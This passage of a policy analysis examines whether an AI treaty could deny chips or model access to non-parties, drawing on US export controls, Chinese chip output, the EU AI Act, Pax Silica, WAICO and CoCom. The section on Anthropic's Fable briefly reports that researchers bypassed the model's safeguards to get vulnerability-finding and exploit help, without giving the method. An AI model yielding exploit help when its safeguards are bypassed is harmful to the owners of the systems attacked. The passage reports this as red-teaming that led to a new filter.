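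Not every chip supplier could block a ruling so easily by appealing to the empty court. The European Union, Japan and China belong to an interim arrangement under which members send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. China could therefore get a final ruling against the European Union if the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, but not against the United States for withholding chips. The European Union changed its law in 2021 to let it retaliate when another country appeals to the empty court, and a large non-party could adopt a similar rule against treaty members.

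After appealing Norway's and Switzerland's steel cases, the United States offered both countries a compromise of mediation or "non-violation" complaints, according to IELP Blog's *Security of Steel Capacity* (2023). In a non-violation complaint, a country argues that it has lost benefits it had reason to expect, even if nobody broke a rule. A government that loses doesn't have to withdraw the measure, but it should make some adjustment, such as lowering tariffs on other goods. Members of an AI treaty could offer friendly non-parties the same remedy. They would keep the chip clause and compensate those countries for part of the harm, but the compensation would also reduce the pressure on them to join.

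Small non-parties would gain little even from a working WTO court. A WTO ruling applies only to the future, and if the losing country ignores it, the winner can raise trade barriers of its own, up to the value of the trade it has lost. Antigua and Barbuda won its betting case against the United States, which never complied. In 2007, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by $21 million a year, a negligible amount for the American economy. A country that had lost its supply of AI chips would be in a similar position unless it made something the chip producers needed.

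## What the chip controls and model bans already in force show

For four years, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of their own chipmaking machines. China's WTO complaint has had no effect on the American controls. This is the longest trial so far of anything like a chip denial clause, but China could not end the American controls by regulating its AI companies or admitting inspectors. The controls are therefore much better evidence of how denial affects a country's computing power than of whether it would persuade a government to sign a treaty.

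### Four years of American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 it began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips.

The first rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links. BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main limit was 4,800,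 and an H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. It is poor for training, but its fast memory lets it run finished models well.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

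| Period | Best Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could legally import | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 16,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker models only | Under 2,400 |
| From August 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,400 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 16,000 |

The United States gave up part of its chip embargo by allowing H200 sales to China, because it wanted the revenue and because some officials thought selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. China made no promise about AI safety in return. Members of a chip treaty would face the same temptation every year, and their largest chip makers would lobby them to give in.

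In February 2026, after the US had reopened the market, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had approved small quantities of the H200 for Chinese customers. She said Nvidia had not yet earned anything from these chips and did not know whether China would let them in. The Chinese government had been pressing the country's companies to buy Chinese chips.

China has also made American controls harder to maintain. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Nine days later China announced worldwide controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. China dominates their supply. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), the two governments then agreed to suspend their new measures, the American one for a year. A non-party that dominates the supply of something other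 countries need can evidently bargain its way out of part of a denial clause.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, is the closest any government has come to offering chips in return for compliance. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier, the United States and 18 allies, could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier, countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial.

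Every other country fell into the middle tier, with an allowance of about 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, for 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count toward this limit. A middle-tier government could double its allowance by signing a technology security agreement with the United States, and individual companies could buy more if they met American security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the aim as giving access to "destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

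The rule also restricted buyers in the top tier. For some purchases, according to JD Supra, they had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that tier, even by renting them out. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. The top tier included Taiwan, which the rule could list as a "destination" without calling it a state. Treaty drafters could use the same wording for Taiwan as a buyer, but they would still need its agreement as a supplier.

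This would have been a useful trial of inducement, but it never ran, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed an agreement in exchange for double the allowance. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it. Chip makers and some middle-tier countries had objected to the caps. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, stating that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

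The rule would have been an imperfect test anyway. The United States alone set the terms, and a country's place in the top tier depended mostly on its existing alliances. The conditions were meant mainly to keep chips and model weights away from China, and did little to restrict what trusted buyers trained.

The Trump administration has made similar bargains one country at a time. In November 2025 it approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Belfield expected these two countries to resent having to regulate AI in return for chips. Their companies accepted the conditions readily enough, but guarding chips is a much smaller concession than accepting limits on training.

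### Chips rented abroad

The early controls applied to shipments of hardware, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of the AI computing power available to China by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Nikkei Asia published the estimates, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

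BIS has since acted against rental in two steps. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). A broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country.

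According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule on remote access to GPUs sets the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across linked data centres that work as one. The rule also applies when a data centre that already owns chips starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

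The American threshold of twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. By Scher and colleagues' figures, that many chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, the largest that MIRI's treaty allows, in about 16 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take more than four years. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one rented site, but a treaty that capped training at MIRI's limit would need a much lower one.

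The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). American companies operating in the five are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department also reserved the option of restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to the Vanguard USA. Such restrictions would extend denial from the rival to the countries that supply it, much as Trager and colleagues would require members to restrict trade with uncertified countries.

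BIS has no staff watching Malaysian data centres, so it relies on their operators to find out who owns their customers, and the operators have a commercial reason not to check closely. MIRI's draft also leaves rental open, but its inspectors would monitor data centres.

BIS has also changed its position on whether its rules cover renting out computing power. It used to advise that they did not, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such rentals. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited rental to Chinese companies, which the National Law Review article openly doubts. Treaty members could avoid this kind of dispute if each passed a law on rental before the treaty took effect.

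### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government has not let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China since 2019. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its export controls in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, and it extended the requirement to more models in 2024. SMIC uses this older technology to make its most advanced chips.

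The United States put some pressure on its allies to act. In December 2024 it extended its rules to more equipment made abroad and to high-bandwidth memory (Covington, 2024), which affected South Korea's memory makers. But it exempted equipment exported from countries with suitable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to adopt the common rules, since doing so frees them from American jurisdiction. It is evidence that suppliers may join a denial scheme for such a benefit, though both countries were American allies with their own worries about China.

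The gaps between these dates gave Chinese chip makers time to stock up. China took 49% of ASML's sales of new machines in the first half of 2024. That year, Chinese companies spent almost $50 billion on chip-making equipment, more than any country had spent before, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of it was for ordinary chips, but some of the same machines can make AI chips. A treaty would give more warning than the American controls did, because governments would spend years negotiating and ratifying it in public. Suppliers would need to restrict equipment before the talks finished, or a government that meant to stay out could buy what it needed first.

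### What China has left

Estimates of chip smuggling into China are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked mostly from press reports, so the range depends on how many cases reporters found. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the ban on the H20. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a single case involving at least $160 million worth of chips.

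These figures can't be added together, and MIRI's range is yet another kind of guess. But all of them show leakage that is large compared with China's own production, so Belfield's expectation of little smuggling no longer looks right.

Estimates of Chinese chip production also differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Reuters reported in 2026 that, according to IDC, Huawei actually shipped around 800,000 and Chinese makers held about two-fifths of their home market. Part of the difference probably comes from chips Huawei had in stock. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI processors, through an intermediary, before it stopped the orders in 2024. Kessler also had a reason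 to present the controls as effective.

Counting chips overstates China's position, because Chinese chips are slower. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two dies, has roughly three-quarters of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two companies' published plans and estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2% in 2027. His forecast rests on assumptions about how many working chips SMIC can make, which no outsider knows. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but Huawei was growing more slowly than Nvidia.

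The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months when it released its V4 model in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, estimated it at about eight months. DeepSeek and CAISI each chose their own tests and had an interest in the result.

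Chinese developers have offset part of their chip shortage by training more efficiently, renting computing power abroad and learning from published research. Some also appear to train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this with its models. DeepSeek still regards its shortage of computing power as its main handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having less computing power for training.

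The seven-month average can't be read as the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. Chinese developers already trailed American ones before October 2022. The controls may also limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than they limit the quality of those companies' best models, and a ranking of models would not show that.

### Buying time or building a rival industry

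Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued for denial in a January 2025 essay. DeepSeek had just matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei argued that efficiency gains lead companies to train larger models, so the number of chips matters more as AI improves, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek fell behind. McGuire, who does not sell AI models, reaches a similar conclusion from the chip figures.

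Most of the case against the controls comes from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that the lost sales were funding Huawei's research and that Chinese programmers were learning to do without Nvidia's software. Huang stood to earn billions of dollars if the controls ended. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument for selling the H20, saying that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

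Chinese companies have made progress. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made usable chips. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the controls. The controls probably brought Chinese suppliers more customers and added urgency to a policy that would have existed anyway. Beijing's coolness towards the H200 counts against Huang's argument, because it suggests that renewed sales would not restore the old dependence.

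Both readings can be right over different periods, as in the earlier worked example, where the loss from denial shrank each year. China's loss has been shrinking in the sense that its companies make more and better chips every year, but growing in the sense that they fall further behind Nvidia, which improves faster.

The evidence that denial has kept China behind a moving frontier supports a treaty like Belfield's. It gives little support to one like MIRI's, which would freeze the frontier, because China's existing chips are more than good enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

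### Eighteen days without Fable

The United States has tried to deny access to a model only once, briefly and for everyone at the same time. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could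 not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not give details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the letter followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic, which wanted the restriction lifted, found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the results are correct, the letter denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese developer was already offering. Denying non-parties a model keeps a capability from them only while no developer outside the treaty can match it, which would not be long with Chinese models less than a year behind.

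On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government early access to future models. Lutnick confirmed on X that his department had worked with the company, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

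It is unclear whether the government had the power to do this. The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied them to the whole world. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is a considerable stretch to call typing a prompt and reading a reply a release of technology, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to identify its legal authority. Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

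A model access clause could take effect far faster than chip denial. The letter cut off hundreds of millions of users within hours, whereas China still had its old chips years after the October 2022 controls. But a treaty would have to restrict access by the country users are in, not by their citizenship. American AI companies already refuse service in China by checking locations and payment details, though these checks are imperfect. To bar a Chinese engineer in California, as the letter did, companies would have to know every user's citizenship.

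The episode doesn't show whether such controls would induce countries to join a treaty. The controls applied to Canada and Britain as strictly as to China, and no government could have ended them by changing its own laws. They ended because Anthropic made concessions. They also lasted only eighteen days, too short a time to show whether foreign customers would switch to Chinese models, the outcome American companies would fear most from a permanent clause.

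### Refusing DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been the main target of national restrictions on foreign AI products. It released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its phone app was among the most popular in the world. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company failed to explain its practices. Taiwan, Australia and several American states barred government agencies from using the app, and the Czech Republic followed in July 2025. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their stores.

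Most of these measures apply to government devices, so they have little effect on DeepSeek's commercial market. The governments imposed them over privacy and spying concerns, and none has said it would lift them if China adopted better AI safety rules.

South Korea's case is more informative. Its privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February 2025, while existing users kept their access. DeepSeek admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law, appointed local representatives and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April. The company changed its conduct to recover a mid-sized market, without any change in Chinese law. This supports the idea that market access gives governments some power over developers, but the changes were easy to make. DeepSeek might have refused if South Korea had asked it to stop training large models.

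Restrictions on the app also left the model itself available. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and Microsoft offered R1 to customers on its own computers within days of the release. A government could ban that too, but it would then be policing its own companies, as German regulators would have to do with Country U's model under the certification scheme. According to Singh's report, Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict their open models.

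### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a broader power, which applies wherever a model comes from. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose such a risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

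If a provider does not comply, or an evaluation raises serious concern about such a risk, the Commission can ask the provider to fix the problem, and can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These duties apply to American and Chinese providers as well as European ones, and most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model that poses a systemic risk. The power is too new for anyone to know whether the Commission would use it against a popular model, or how it would remove weights that European companies had already downloaded.

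The EU AI Act's design is close to the alternative that a non-party would raise at the WTO. Like the shipping treaties' rule for ships from non-parties, it puts little pressure on governments, because a developer in a country with no AI law can sell its model in Europe if it meets the Act's requirements.

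## Whether the clauses would harden rival blocs

Treaty members who refused to sell chips to non-parties, or to buy their AI products, would be asking governments to take sides, and some of those governments might respond by building a system of their own. European regulators, by contrast, can deal with a Chinese or American developer without asking its government to join anything.

### How exclusion could split the system

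The clauses could harden a rival bloc if the countries outside a treaty can together supply themselves. One excluded country may not be able to afford a chip industry, but a large group can share the cost of the factories and buy what they produce. The group could then sell chips and models to any country that treaty members had cut off. This would weaken the penalty for staying out, as the chip-making state does in the worked example. The group could also adopt its own AI rules, or none.

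The greater loss for safety would be information, because treaty members would know least about the developers most able to overtake them. Outsiders know a fair amount about Chinese AI today because developers such as DeepSeek publish their weights and technical reports, and some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, where the operator can see how much computing they use. A developer that trained in secret on Huawei chips inside China would give outsiders neither kind of information. Belfield's chip registry would initially include no Chinese companies, so it would not cover those chips.

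A rival bloc would probably form around models sooner than around chips, so a clause on model access would send customers to it faster than chip denial would. A company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Chinese models have gained ground even with American companies, and China is aiming for wide adoption of its cheaper, open models worldwide. A country that loses access to Nvidia's chips has a much harder time finding a replacement, because Huawei cannot yet make enough for China.

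Import bans could split markets even if most governments did not want blocs. Suppose treaty members accept only products whose supply chains they have certified, and China and its partners do the same. If Germany were in the first group and Indonesia in the second, a software company in Nairobi that sells to both would need two versions of its product, each built with different models. Many small companies would sell only to the larger market, which would give their governments a commercial reason to align with that bloc.

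The worry about rival blocs is much weaker if the non-parties are few, poor or at odds with one another. Leaving out a dozen small countries with no chip industry would not produce a rival system. In practice the argument is about China and how many countries would side with it.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI, from raw materials to finished chips. VOA (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure, and did not want to isolate any country. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined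 in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which credits the *Financial Times*.

On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree that they need to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and "sensitive technologies". These technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would bring a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage.

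The San Francisco Declaration does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale. Its signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own export rules. They do not name the hostile actors, set a safety standard for AI developers, or provide a procedure for outside countries to qualify to join. They propose five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience. Those groups could later agree on common export controls, but the declaration does not require them to.

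Its signatories also lack two suppliers that a chip denial clause would need. Taiwan did not sign, and the Netherlands did not sign on the day. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, the *Financial Times* reported that Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

The declaration uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "artificial intelligence". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that President Trump ordered the change for the US government. A footnote in the declaration explains that the two terms mean the same thing for some participants. Treaty drafters will have to be careful with the term, because members of the MIRI agreement promise not to build superintelligence, while current American documents use the word for ordinary AI such as the software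 in a customer service chatbot.

Responding to the declaration the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines, according to VOA. China would very likely raise the same objections to a chip treaty it could not join.

Belonging to Pax Silica did not guarantee a country easier access to chips. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department announced a rule adding it to the countries needing licences for advanced chips.

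### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* gives the full list, which also includes Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia, Serbia and South Africa. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology site and a weak source on diplomacy, but its list agrees with the names Xinhua gives.

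Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home. The Russian government accepted it later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

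China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, and includes wider access to AI technology among its aims. Neither description includes a duty for members to restrict trade with non-members or to regulate their own developers.

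WAICO's work on standards matters most for the bloc argument, because if its members agreed on their own tests for AI products, they would have the beginnings of a rival to the certificates that Trager and colleagues propose. It is too early to know whether they will. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

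WAICO remains formally open to China's rivals. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join before the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. China also invited the European Commission, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relies on a report from Brussels. Beijing risked little by inviting them, because neither was likely to accept, and the invitations let it describe WAICO as open and Pax Silica as closed.

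### The call for control and the US–China talks

Another group, made up of 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, asked for binding safety rules in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols backed by compulsory testing and outside review. Governments would agree on common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The leaders also want the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

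The verification body is the part closest to a frontier AI treaty, and its supporters had the IAEA in mind. But the call is a political statement that does not oblige signatories to deny chips or refuse products. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign. Without the United States, Japan and South Korea, the supporters could not run a chip embargo.

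The United States and China have been talking separately. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to pursue a dialogue on AI, though little came of it over the summer, according to the Associated Press. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

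The channel is for incidents, but the two governments have not published what counts as one. The Tribune's article compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what counted as a nuclear incident. In mid-November the notification mechanism was still not working, and officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA.

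Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. But the next day he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, and that competition over AI would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

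Chips remained in dispute, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American limits on rented computing, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump suggested that week that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He did not ask China to change how it regulates AI in return. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

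Governments restrict trade in AI through their own laws, and none of these arrangements adds a common duty to do so.

| Arrangement | Participants | What they agreed | Duty toward non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine Pax Silica partners at signing | What to protect in AI supply chains; five proposed working groups | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | An organisation for cooperation, technical standards and wider access to AI | None in its stated aims and functions |
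| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union | Support for compulsory testing, incident reports and a possible UN body | None |
| US–China talks, September to November 2026 | The United States and China | A dialogue, a channel for incidents, an unwritten understanding on military decisions | None |

### What CoCom delayed and what it cost

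The nearest historical parallel to a chip embargo against a rival bloc is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, and later from China. When it ended in 1994, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members had no treaty, but they met privately in Paris and kept common lists of restricted goods, which each government enforced through its own licences. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others.

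By the 1980s the Soviet Union was many years behind in computing. Its planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and later copied designs from Intel and the Digital Equipment Corporation, so Soviet users got machines that Western customers had already replaced. CoCom probably lengthened the delay, especially by keeping out equipment for mass-producing chips. But central planning also held Soviet factories back, and historians can't separate the two effects precisely. Soviet agents also got around the controls. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave France documents that revealed a large programme for stealing Western technology. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons and missiles, which had first claim on money and engineers.

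The delay cost the members sales. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that national security export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate covers all such American controls, including licences for sales to friendly countries, so CoCom's share was smaller.

Western Europe and Japan wanted to trade with communist countries more than the United States did, and the allies argued about it repeatedly. During the Korean War they restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China on its own in 1957, and most of the others soon followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and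 Reagan gave up within five months.

The worst breach came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied machine tools and controllers that could make quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. Congress responded by barring both companies' products from the United States for three years, which meant punishing companies from two close allies. Controls on AI chips would carry the same risk, since a single careless exporter could undo years of restraint by everyone else.

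The Soviet bloc predated CoCom, and the Soviet Union had founded its own trade organisation, Comecon, earlier in 1949. Stalin argued in 1952 that the Western embargo had strengthened the communist countries' separate market, though he thought their own cooperation mattered more. China's case better supports the argument that exclusion hardens blocs. The Soviet bloc's share of China's trade grew from roughly a third in 1950 to more than two-thirds a few years later, while Western countries were restricting trade with China. Mao had already allied with Moscow and gone to war in Korea, so the embargo reinforced a choice he had made for other reasons. The two countries fell out around 1960 with much of the embargo still in place, showing that exclusion can push countries closer together for a while without making them reliable partners.

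The Soviet Union had no agreed way to end the CoCom embargo, such as admitting inspectors. CoCom therefore shows what happens when allies deny technology to a rival indefinitely, but not whether an offer of membership would have changed the rival's behaviour. The Soviet Union also bought little from the West, whereas China trades heavily with nearly every country that would have to enforce a chip treaty. Those countries would have more to lose from a long dispute than CoCom's members did.

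### A treaty with both powers inside

The most direct way to avoid a rival bloc is for the United States and China to found the treaty together, because any group of non-parties would then need many years to make competitive AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose drawing in other states with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and keeping economic sanctions in reserve.

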